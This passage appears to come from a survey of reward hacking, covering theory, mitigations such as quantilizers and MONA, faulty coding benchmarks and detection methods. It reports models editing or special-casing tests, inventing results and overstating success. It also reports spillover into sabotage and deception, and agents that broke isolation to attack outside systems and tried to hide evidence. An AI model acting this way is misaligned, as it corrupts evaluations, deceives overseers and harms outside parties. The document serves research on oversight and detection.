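Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M using a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They searched up to 8,192 answers per question. The highest true reward in each search was nearly linear in √log M, with an R² between 0.947 and 0.992 across ten settings. A line in log M fitted nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when the labels were noisy. The theory explains why gains level off but not why they reverse, because the ideal proxy in its proofs never overstates an answer's expected reward. Neither this study nor the original one used human judges, so both leave out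 the errors people make when judging answers.

### Sudden changes as agents grow more capable

Some hacks appear abruptly, so developers cannot always rely on stopping when the gains begin to shrink. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan and colleagues trained agents of varying capacity on nine flawed proxies across four environments. Some proxies gave the wrong weights to the right goals, such as commuting time and acceleration in traffic, while others measured a goal in the wrong way or over too small an area. They saw hacking with five of the nine proxies, and behaviour changed suddenly as capacity grew in four of the nine cases.

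A search can produce such a jump even if the number of answers it considers grows smoothly. If one answer in a million is flawed, the chance of selecting a flawed answer is 0.1% for a search over 1,000 answers, 10% for 100,000, 63% for a million and over 99.99% for ten million. Developers who tested only the smaller searches would have little warning. Increasing an agent's capacity may cause a similar jump if a hack requires a skill that smaller agents lack.

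The evidence from language models in 2022 was more reassuring. When Gao and colleagues optimised models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, the true reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same. But they compared only two sizes and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could deliberately manipulate the proxy.

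### When reward errors are heavy-tailed

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the proxy is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Some policies then get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero, while their true reward is no better than the reference policy's.

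These policies behave almost exactly like the reference policy, but occasionally give an answer with a very large error. If a policy's error exceeds t in a fraction 10/t of its answers, its average proxy reward rises by at least 10, whatever the value of t. The table compares the KL divergence when the reference policy's error exceeds t with probability 1/t² (a heavy tail) and with probability e⁻ᵗ (a light tail).

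| Threshold t | Share of answers above it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty disappears as the errors become larger and rarer, while the chi-squared divergence discussed earlier stays near 100 in all three rows. With the light tail, KL rises by about one unit for each unit of worthless reward the policy gains.

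Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty enough makes the true reward as high as one likes, provided that the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and that the true reward has no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and they think it probably fails in practice. In the earlier medical examples, the features that raised the score also made the answers worse.

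Two open reward models were tested for heavy tails. On 16,000 answers from a chatbot, the larger model's rewards were approximately normal. A second test searched directly for text with an extreme reward. A policy that used the best text from this search 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but gain only about 0.02 in average reward. These results suggest that the tails were light, although the tests measured the rewards and not the errors in them.

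A bounded reward, such as the share of tests passed, keeps the proxy reward from growing without limit, but it doesn't protect against the flaw from the start of this section, which a policy can exploit just by reaching the top score. Even with heavy tails, only some of the policies that do well under the penalty are harmful, so whether training finds them depends on how it proceeds.

### Stopping early and choosing from the top

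The simplest way to limit the search is to end it early. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the true reward as early stopping. The penalty changed when training settled but did not raise the true reward at any given divergence. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

Under the best-of-n formula, stopping at half the ideal value of d or overshooting it by 50% still gives 75% of the maximum gain. Developers can therefore stop well before the expected peak and keep most of the gain. But they need to estimate where the peak is, either by measuring the true reward or by relying on a curve fitted to similar models. Early stopping also gives little protection against a hack that appears suddenly before the planned stopping point.

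Jessica Taylor proposed another limit, the quantilizer, in 2015. It ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy reward and chooses at random from the top fraction q. The quantilizer is therefore at most 1/q times as likely as the reference policy to take any given action. With q at 1%, an answer that the reference policy gives once in a million appears at most once in 10,000, whatever its score. If the reference policy causes an average harm of h, the quantilizer causes an average harm of at most h/q.

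Sampling at random from the top 1% of answers gives a lower proxy reward than taking the best of a million. If scores are normally distributed, the averages are 2.7 and 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-n selection with a small n has a similar guarantee, because it makes any answer at most n times as likely as it would be in a single draw. The best of 100 answers averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

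Making q very small removes the benefit if the errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues show that, under slightly stronger conditions on the tails, the average true reward of answers above a proxy threshold returns to the reference average as the threshold rises, because high scores then come almost entirely from error.

Quantilizers also need a safe reference policy. If the reference policy hacks in 1% of its answers, a 1% quantilizer can hack every time. On long tasks, the designer has to rank whole sequences of actions, because ranking each action separately weakens the guarantee at every step. Choosing from the top 10% of actions at each of ten steps can make a harmful sequence up to 10 billion times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

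### Short horizons with human foresight

Some hacks need several steps, with the early ones making the later reward easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) as a way to remove the incentive for these hacks without having to detect them. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action according to the rewards that follow it. MONA uses only the action's immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which is a forecast of how useful the action will be. The overseer must not base this approval on the action's actual consequences.

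In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward for writing valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the task, and another based on how many of those tests its code passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests. For a task that required removing repeated elements from a list, it wrote the same test several times, checking only that an empty list gave an empty list, and then wrote code that always returned an empty list.

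MONA used the same rewards, but the reward for the code no longer reinforced the choice of tests. On average over ten training runs, the model scored lower on its own tests and higher on a separate set of good ones. But Farquhar and colleagues had prompted the model to start out as a bad programmer, because it could already do most of the tasks.

Researchers varied the length of an agent's horizon in a small gridworld. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees this. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push two boxes in for double the reward. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents with the shortest horizon often failed at the task, but an intermediate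 horizon could still give good performance without hacking.

The restriction on approval was essential. In another experiment, a model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan from the summary alone. Nationality did not affect the decisions when approval came from a language model that rated the summary. But when a fixed copy of the model made the decision and approval was based on the result, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary.

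MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the stored answer. The method also prevents agents from learning good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

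### Checking each experience before learning from it

Another approach lets the agent plan far ahead but checks what it is about to learn. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, call their method MCVL. The agent first learns to predict rewards and returns from data without any hacking. Whenever it later receives a reward that differs noticeably from its prediction, it does the following:

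1. Make two copies of the agent, and train one with the new experience and the other without it.
2. Run both copies and score their behaviour with the agent's current estimates of reward and return.
3. Keep the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well.

In one test environment, an agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives it 5 points for an action that moves the box down. If the agent learned from those points, it would start to visit the cell and neglect the box. That behaviour scores low under its current estimates, so the agent discards the experience.

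If the estimates of both copies' true returns are off by at most ε, the method rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and accepts any that would raise it by more than 2ε. This holds because two errors of at most ε cannot reverse a difference larger than 2ε. But the guarantee covers each decision separately, so small losses can still add up over many decisions. The estimates also have to be accurate for a policy that hacks, even though the agent has never seen hacking.

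Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten training runs each. The ordinary learning methods hacked the reward in all seven. MCVL's final true performance was close to that of agents trained on the true reward, but its checks take extra computing time because each one trains and runs two extra agents.

The initial data supplied much of the information about what the designers wanted. For the gridworlds, the researchers built versions in which the agent could not hack. In the environment where a supervisor is sometimes absent, the agent began in a version where the supervisor was always present, so its estimates always included a penalty for the shortcut. In the tomato-watering environment, MCVL worked only when the simulator used for scoring showed which tomatoes were really wet. The robot tasks required less preparation, because an agent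 moving at random was unlikely to trigger the faults, so it could collect its own initial data.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) instead reduces the reward wherever value estimates or annotators disagree. The paper reports up to 93.6% fewer hacking incidents, but the annotators were simulated. The method would not reduce the reward for an error that all the estimates and annotators share.

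### Can patching keep up?

Farquhar and colleagues say developers usually respond to reward hacking by patching, which means noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward so that it no longer rewards it. One pessimistic argument is that this must eventually fail, because longer and more open tasks give agents many more strategies, and so more ways to exploit a reward. Training also explores those strategies with rapidly growing computing power, while people find and fix the flaws by hand. The proxy can score any number of an agent's attempts, but developers have only a limited number of reliable judgements about what they want.

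The arithmetic at the start of this section supports the argument for auditing before training. Each tenfold increase in the search exposes flaws about ten times rarer, so the audit has to grow tenfold to find them too.

Auditing after optimisation takes far fewer checks than auditing before it, because the search has already found the flaw. In the best-of-a-million example, 63% of the selected answers are flawed, so an audit of five has a 99% chance of including one. The reward-repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues uses this effect by having people judge the optimised policy. But this works only if the judges recognise the flaw, and a stronger agent may find flaws that they can't recognise.

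Regularly retraining the reward model on new judgements is a systematic way to patch it. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this case by assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up. Under those assumptions, dividing the training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, lets the policy go k times as far before the true reward peaks, and the peak is k times as high. They expect this to hold only up to some number of rounds. Even then, each round requires new judgements, so developers must collect more of them as optimisation increases.

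The argument applies less to methods that limit the search. A 1% quantilizer makes a harmful action at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, however much computing power is used to rank the actions. MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks without anyone having to list them, although developers would still need to patch single-step ones. MCVL is more vulnerable because it depends on its estimates remaining accurate as the agent discovers stranger strategies.

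These limits last only as long as developers accept the lower scores that come with them. A developer who wants a higher score can increase a quantilizer's selectivity or lengthen MONA's horizon, but either change brings back some of the risk. Limiting the search sacrifices more performance as the reference policy falls further behind what full optimisation could achieve. Better judgements would allow a wider search at the same risk, but if the ceiling derived by Aouad and colleagues applies, doubling the achievable gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power.

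## Reward hacking in current language models

Developers don't need a person to judge every attempt if a program can check the work. For a maths problem, the program compares the model's final answer with a stored one. For a programming task, it runs unit tests, which are short programs that call the model's code and compare its results with the expected ones. The model makes several attempts at each task, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the passing attempts more likely.

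Rewards from checks such as unit tests avoid some faults of learned rewards. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts the case of a reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" persona. The reward model happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT began to mention them. A unit test isn't trained on data, so it can't learn such a bias, but it can still pass incorrect code or fail correct code.

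Each error makes the other more harmful. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task, of which 20 are right.

| The test | Right attempts passed | Wrong attempts passed | Share of rewarded attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes 5% of wrong work | 20 | 4 | 17% |
| Also fails half of the right work | 10 | 4 | 29% |
| Also fails all of the right work | 0 | 4 | 100% |

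In the last row, training reinforces only wrong attempts. A test that is too strict can therefore make hacking the only way to earn a reward.

### Tests that fail right work

Developers seldom publish the tests they train models on, but public benchmarks grade code the same way. SWE-bench uses problems that programmers have already solved in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and its solution must pass tests it cannot see. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

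OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not specify. For example, one set of tests imports a function by a name that the description never mentions, so many correct solutions fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for. In one of these problems, the tests covered three bugs but the description covered only one.

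The 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3, a strong model, often failed. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. Choosing problems this way also made the audit better at finding tests that reject correct solutions than tests that accept incorrect ones, since most tests that accept incorrect solutions would be among the problems o3 seemed to solve.

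GPT-5.2 still solved 31 faulty problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original solution or exact wording of some problems. It concluded that the models had been trained on those problems, which means that high scores on such tests partly measure memory.

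OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. After an automated filter flagged 286 tasks, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The audit also looked for tests that can pass incomplete work. The engineers most often blamed such tests in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

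Before the audit, the best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At that rate, the leading model passed about 587 tasks, but even by the agents' lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, through weak tests, memory or a lucky guess at what the tests checked for. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

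### Tests that pass wrong work

Incorrect work can pass tests even when the agent does not try to game them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran an agent on a small set of real programming tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

METR also found models exploiting its scorers, and published a study of this in June 2025. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) recounts one example, in which a model tampered with the time function to trick the scoring program. METR tried several instructions to prevent such hacks, with the following results (reproduced in Rogero).

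| Instruction added to the task | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| To stick to approaches that the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| Not to cheat | 80% |
| Not to hack the reward | 70% |
| To take no shortcuts, because the result will support Alzheimer's research | 70% |

The table does not give the number of attempts, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but no instruction came close to stopping the hacking.

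Measuring such behaviour usually requires someone to judge whether a solution was a hack. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by making tasks that no honest solution can pass. They took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the description. For example, if the description implies that a function should return 4, the altered test requires 5. A second version keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it. They told the models to follow the description and not to modify the tests, and counted every pass as cheating.

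On 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 cheated on 76% with the first kind of change and 54% with the second. On 103 short, self-contained programming problems with the first kind of change, it cheated on only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected value, counted how often a test had called it so that it could return different outputs for the same input, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

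Zhong and colleagues also varied the conditions:

- **Instructions.** On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with a looser prompt to 1% with one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the larger tasks, a similar change lowered it only from 66% to 54%.
- **A way out.** When models could end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's rate on the larger tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.
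- **Access to the tests.** Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores, but models could still write code that recognised the tests.
- **Repeated submissions.** Letting models try again after a failure raised the average pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

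The first two results may help explain why METR's instructions had so little effect. "Please do not cheat" rules out one way of finishing the task but doesn't offer another, while Zhong and colleagues' most effective changes gave the model something else to do. A high cheating rate under a loose prompt is also hard to interpret, because the loosest prompt told the model both to follow the description and to pass all the tests. It couldn't do both, so the rate partly measures which instruction it followed.

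### Rates in 2026

Later studies used tasks that models could solve honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs, such as searching logs and building data pipelines, where shortcuts were available. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in small machine-learning tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that agents routinely tried to cheat on the hardest tasks. Rogero cites a review by Cursor, a coding software company, which used a model to examine 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro.

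| Source | Models and tasks | Rate of hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Thaman | 13 models on solvable multi-step tasks | 0% to 13.9% of runs |
| *BAITBENCH* | Seven agents on tasks with planted shortcuts | 57.1% of runs |
| 80,000 Hours, quoting METR | Claude Opus 4.6 on a very hard programming task | about 80% of attempts |
| Rogero, citing Cursor | Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro | 63% of successful runs |

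These figures do not form a trend, because the tasks and the definitions of hacking differ. Cursor counts runs in which the model looked up a known solution instead of working one out, while Thaman counts any use of the grader's own files. In one run, o3 had to find certain entries in a large log, which takes about eight steps. It listed the files in its folder, found one containing the answers, and copied them in two steps. The answers were correct, and the task description neither mentioned the file nor forbade using it. In a clearer case of hacking, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions and saw that the program never loaded the model it was supposed to receive. DeepSeek-R1-Zero then submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

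Findings also differ on whether models hack more when tasks are harder. Thaman found that models with almost no hacking on standard tasks hacked more on harder versions, which fits the 2016 prediction of Amodei and colleagues. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original was easier. These findings could both be right. Making a solvable task harder lowers the chance of honest success, so a shortcut becomes more attractive. On an impossible task that chance is already zero, and a difficult codebase may just make the cheat harder to work out.

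Hacking has no consistent relationship with capability either. According to Rogero, Cursor found more hacking in more capable models except among GPT models, and Zhong and colleagues found the same except among Claude models, while *SpecBench* found smaller gaps in stronger models.

Reinforcement learning is a more likely cause. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and pretraining, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Thaman found a hacking rate of 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

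Fixing the environment worked better than instructing the model. When Thaman removed shortcuts, for example by blocking access to the grader's files, the hacking rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 88%, and models completed as many tasks as before. In *BAITBENCH*, prompts that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 points.

Reward hacking also occurs outside tests. Rogero reports that Transluce, a research organisation, examined records of people using coding agents and found that the agents often overstated their success or weakened the processes for reviewing their work. Transluce classed this behaviour as severe in nearly 2% of the sessions.

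### How hacking distorts measurement

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's main measure of a model's ability is its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

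| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could have. Leaving it out avoids both assumptions but removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. Even 11.3 hours is not a safe lower bound, because any undetected cheating still counts as success.

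METR had to rely instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. Hacking may have inflated those scores too, but that would strengthen this conclusion, because the model would then be less capable than it appeared. Inflated scores would be a more serious problem for a developer trying to show that a new model is better than the last.

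### Hacking that spreads to other behaviour

So far the harm has been bad work and misleading scores. In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on whether learning to hack rewards also changes a model's behavior elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating rewards and then trained it in real programming environments.

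As the model learned to reward hack, its other misbehaviour also increased. According to Rogero's summary, the increase was drastic and included deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only casual conversations could have believed the problem was solved.

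The instructions the model received during training made a large difference. Strict instructions not to hack made sabotage and lying more likely. Telling the model that hacking was allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduced the spread from hacking to such behavior. One explanation is that a model rewarded for hacking also learns to disobey, unless it had permission to hack. Rogero notes that the reason is still poorly understood.

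Inoculation prompting leaves the faulty reward in place, so the model can still learn to hack. In a separate study of the technique, Anthropic found that effective prompts were hard to predict and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect. Rogero also cites Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that common remedies can hide the misbehaviour so that it appears only in certain contexts.

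Because the researchers supplied the hints, the experiment shows what can happen once a model has learned to hack, but not how often ordinary training leads to this. A 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues, as described by Thaman, makes the general effect more credible. In that study, models trained on examples of minor reward hacks went on to hack in new settings and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated ones.

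### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of this activity came from an internal research model.

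Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

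OpenAI had mistakenly given many of the agents impossible tasks. Like the models in *ImpossibleBench*, these agents could pass only by cheating. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the answers the tests required. But in their written reasoning, they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject answers obtained by cheating. So they looked for ways to deceive the scorer or falsify the record, and hoped to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face.

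Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. The agents' writing supports this, and so do their actions, since they already had a way to produce the answers. However, OpenAI's own investigation was still under way, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say they note any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

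Earlier training may have contributed. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had been exploiting one of the company's internal systems for more than two months, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Rogero argues that this training had reinforced cooperative hacking. That is plausible, but the order of events doesn't prove it.

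### What can be inferred about motives

These studies measure what models did and what they wrote while doing it. We can only infer whether a model understood that it was cheating or was trying to deceive anyone. METR drew a strong inference from its 2025 results, concluding that the models are aware that their cheating goes against what users want "and cheat anyway". *BAITBENCH* likewise reports that agents often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid.

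Other evidence is less clear. Thaman found an explicit justification in the written reasoning of 72% of hacking episodes, but many presented the exploit as ordinary problem-solving. DeepSeek-R1-Zero explained its invented figures as a way to produce a valid submission in the time available. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that contradicted the task description and claimed that this code kept the software compatible with older versions. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. Written reasoning also does not always reveal what caused an action.

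A more direct test is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes. Rogero describes such an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They trained versions of o3 on different claims about what users and developers wanted and what the grader would reward, then gave them tasks where these conflicted. The model strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and did so more as reinforcement learning progressed. This is better evidence that o3 was pursuing the reward itself than an explanation written by the model afterwards would be, although it concerns only one model.

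METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the behaviour and OpenAI had reported it. But in some of the reported incidents, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR warns that if future models appear to misbehave much less, that may be because they have learned to avoid detection.

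## Detecting reward hacking at affordable cost

Training produces far too many runs for engineers to find out how often a model hacks by reading the full record of each one. Developers therefore use an automatic detector to flag suspicious runs and have people review only those. The detector's recall is the share of hacked runs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of honest runs it flags.

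Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs contain a hack, and a detector has 95% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate. It flags 95 of the hacked runs and 198 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about a third of its 293 alarms are real. If a review takes half an hour, checking the alarms takes about 147 hours, or 1.5 hours for each hack found. Reading all 10,000 runs would take 5,000 hours, or 50 hours for each hack.

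With a share p of hacked runs, a recall of r and a false-alarm rate of f, reviewers read on average

1 + f(1 − p) / (rp)

flagged runs for each hack they find. The table uses the same recall and false-alarm rate as the example.

| Runs with a hack | Alarms in 10,000 runs | Share of alarms that are real | Reviews per hack found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,130 | 84% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 293 | 32% | 3.1 |
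| 0.1% | 209 | 4.5% | 22 |

When hacks are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate saves more time than raising recall. In the middle row, perfect recall would still leave 3.0 reviews per hack, while halving the false-alarm rate would leave 2.0.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 gave similar figures. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports that METR found hacks in 18 of 789 runs, and that METR's monitor missed 16.7% of the hacks and raised false alarms on 4.6% of the other runs. That works out to 15 real alarms and about 35 false ones.

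### Hidden tests

The cheapest way to detect reward hacking in code is to run tests that the agent never sees. Gabor and colleagues gave coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 154 hard programming problems, with most of the tests in a folder that the agents could read and edit. The researchers hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and flagged any solution that passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one.

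This happened 14 times. Seven of the flagged solutions were hacks, and four were honest mistakes, such as a correct method that ran too slowly. The other three were heuristics that work on many inputs but do not solve the general problem.

Ten random hidden tests almost always expose a solution that is wrong on half of all inputs, but they have only a 65% chance of exposing one that is wrong on 10%. They also have about a 10% chance of flagging an honest solution that is wrong on 1% of inputs.

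Hidden tests have the same gaps as the collection they come from. Three heuristic solutions to one problem passed both the visible and hidden tests because the tests covered the problem's inputs poorly. The rule also misses agents that try to hack but still fail a visible test. Those attempts earn no reward when the reward requires passing every test, but they matter when studying how often a model tries to hack.

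Gabor and colleagues also checked whether an agent had changed the test files, which takes almost no computation. In several runs, Google's agent deleted the test script after its correct solution had passed, so the check flagged those runs even though the agent had gained nothing from the deletion.

### A second score for a sample of runs

Many tasks have no hidden tests, but developers may have an evaluation that is more reliable than the proxy and too expensive to use on every run. They can apply it to a random sample and compare the two scores. If an expert rejects 20 of 100 randomly chosen passing runs, the expert would probably reject between 13% and 29% of all passing runs, however many there are.

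A random sample of 100 is enough to reveal a large gap but will usually miss rare hacks. Developers can sample more heavily from the highest-scoring runs, which are the most likely to exploit errors in the proxy, but they then have to reweight the results to estimate the overall rate of hacking.

For some tasks, a program can compute the second score. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reran agents' submissions on data that the agents had not used and flagged large drops in the score. Some exploits still passed this check. Ordinary overfitting can also cause a drop, so Huang and colleagues did not rely on the rerun alone to label a hack.

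### Planted loopholes

With the methods so far, someone still has to decide whether a suspicious run is a hack. Planting the loophole in advance makes this easier. Zhong and colleagues, for example, used a language model to write contradictory tests that make tasks impossible, so every pass counts as cheating. For the larger tasks, they then discarded any altered test that the original solution or an empty submission could pass, which removed 8.8% of one type and 3.4% of the other.

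When a loophole is optional, a run can score high without exploiting it. *BAITBENCH* therefore had two language models judge whether each run exploited it, based on the run's file accesses, calls to the scoring program, final code and written report, along with scores recomputed on public and held-out data. The models were told what kind of shortcut to look for, but their labels can still be wrong.

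Planted loopholes take work to build and reveal only the kinds of hack their designers thought of. A model may also behave differently if it recognises the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation that replayed 54,218 past coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records.

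Planted loopholes have a more lasting use in measuring other detectors. Once developers have a collection of known hacks, they can count how many a less resource-intensive method finds.

### A model that reads the actions

A language model can read an agent's code or the record of its actions and judge whether the agent hacked. This takes at least one model call per run, and more for long records. Gabor and colleagues gave GPT-5 the problem and the final code for 308 solutions, 12 of which were hacks. It caught 10 of the 12 and raised three false alarms. Both misses and two of the false alarms involved problems with faulty tests, where the right label was debatable. With only 12 hacks, the true recall could be from about 52% to 98%.

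Cheating is harder to detect on larger tasks. Zhong and colleagues found that language-model monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on short programming problems but only 42–65% on tasks from real software projects. If the recall in the opening example were 50%, only one alarm in five would be correct.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used several stages to judge 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks:

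1. A simple program scans each run for known warning signs, such as access to the project's history or to files used in grading.
2. A language model reads the run, the warning signs and the submission. It treats the pass as legitimate unless it finds evidence otherwise.
3. A second model challenges the verdict.
4. If the two disagree, another model decides.

The judges called a run a hack only if they had evidence showing how the agent got around the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected or was meant to affect the grade. They put other undeserved passes in a separate category, because these may show only that the tests were weak. With this strict standard, the judges raise fewer false alarms but probably miss hacks that leave little evidence of intent.

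Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand to check the automatic verdicts. They agreed with each other on 31, and the automatic verdicts matched their labels on all 31. This is encouraging, but a system with a 9% error rate would still match all 31 about one time in 20. The 31 were also the easier cases, since the researchers disagreed about the other eight.

In a study of research agents, Huang and colleagues tested a panel of language models that read only the submitted code and reported score. The panel missed 6.5% of confirmed hacks, and it missed a larger share when agents instructed to evade review could try again after feedback. It raised no false alarms on 102 honest submissions, but the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 1% of runs contained hacks, about four in five alarms would be false.

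### Reading the chain of thought

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can reveal an intention that the actions leave unclear. In March 2025, Baker and co-authors at OpenAI published a study of monitors that read the chain of thought. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) reports that these monitors outperformed monitors that saw only the outcome.

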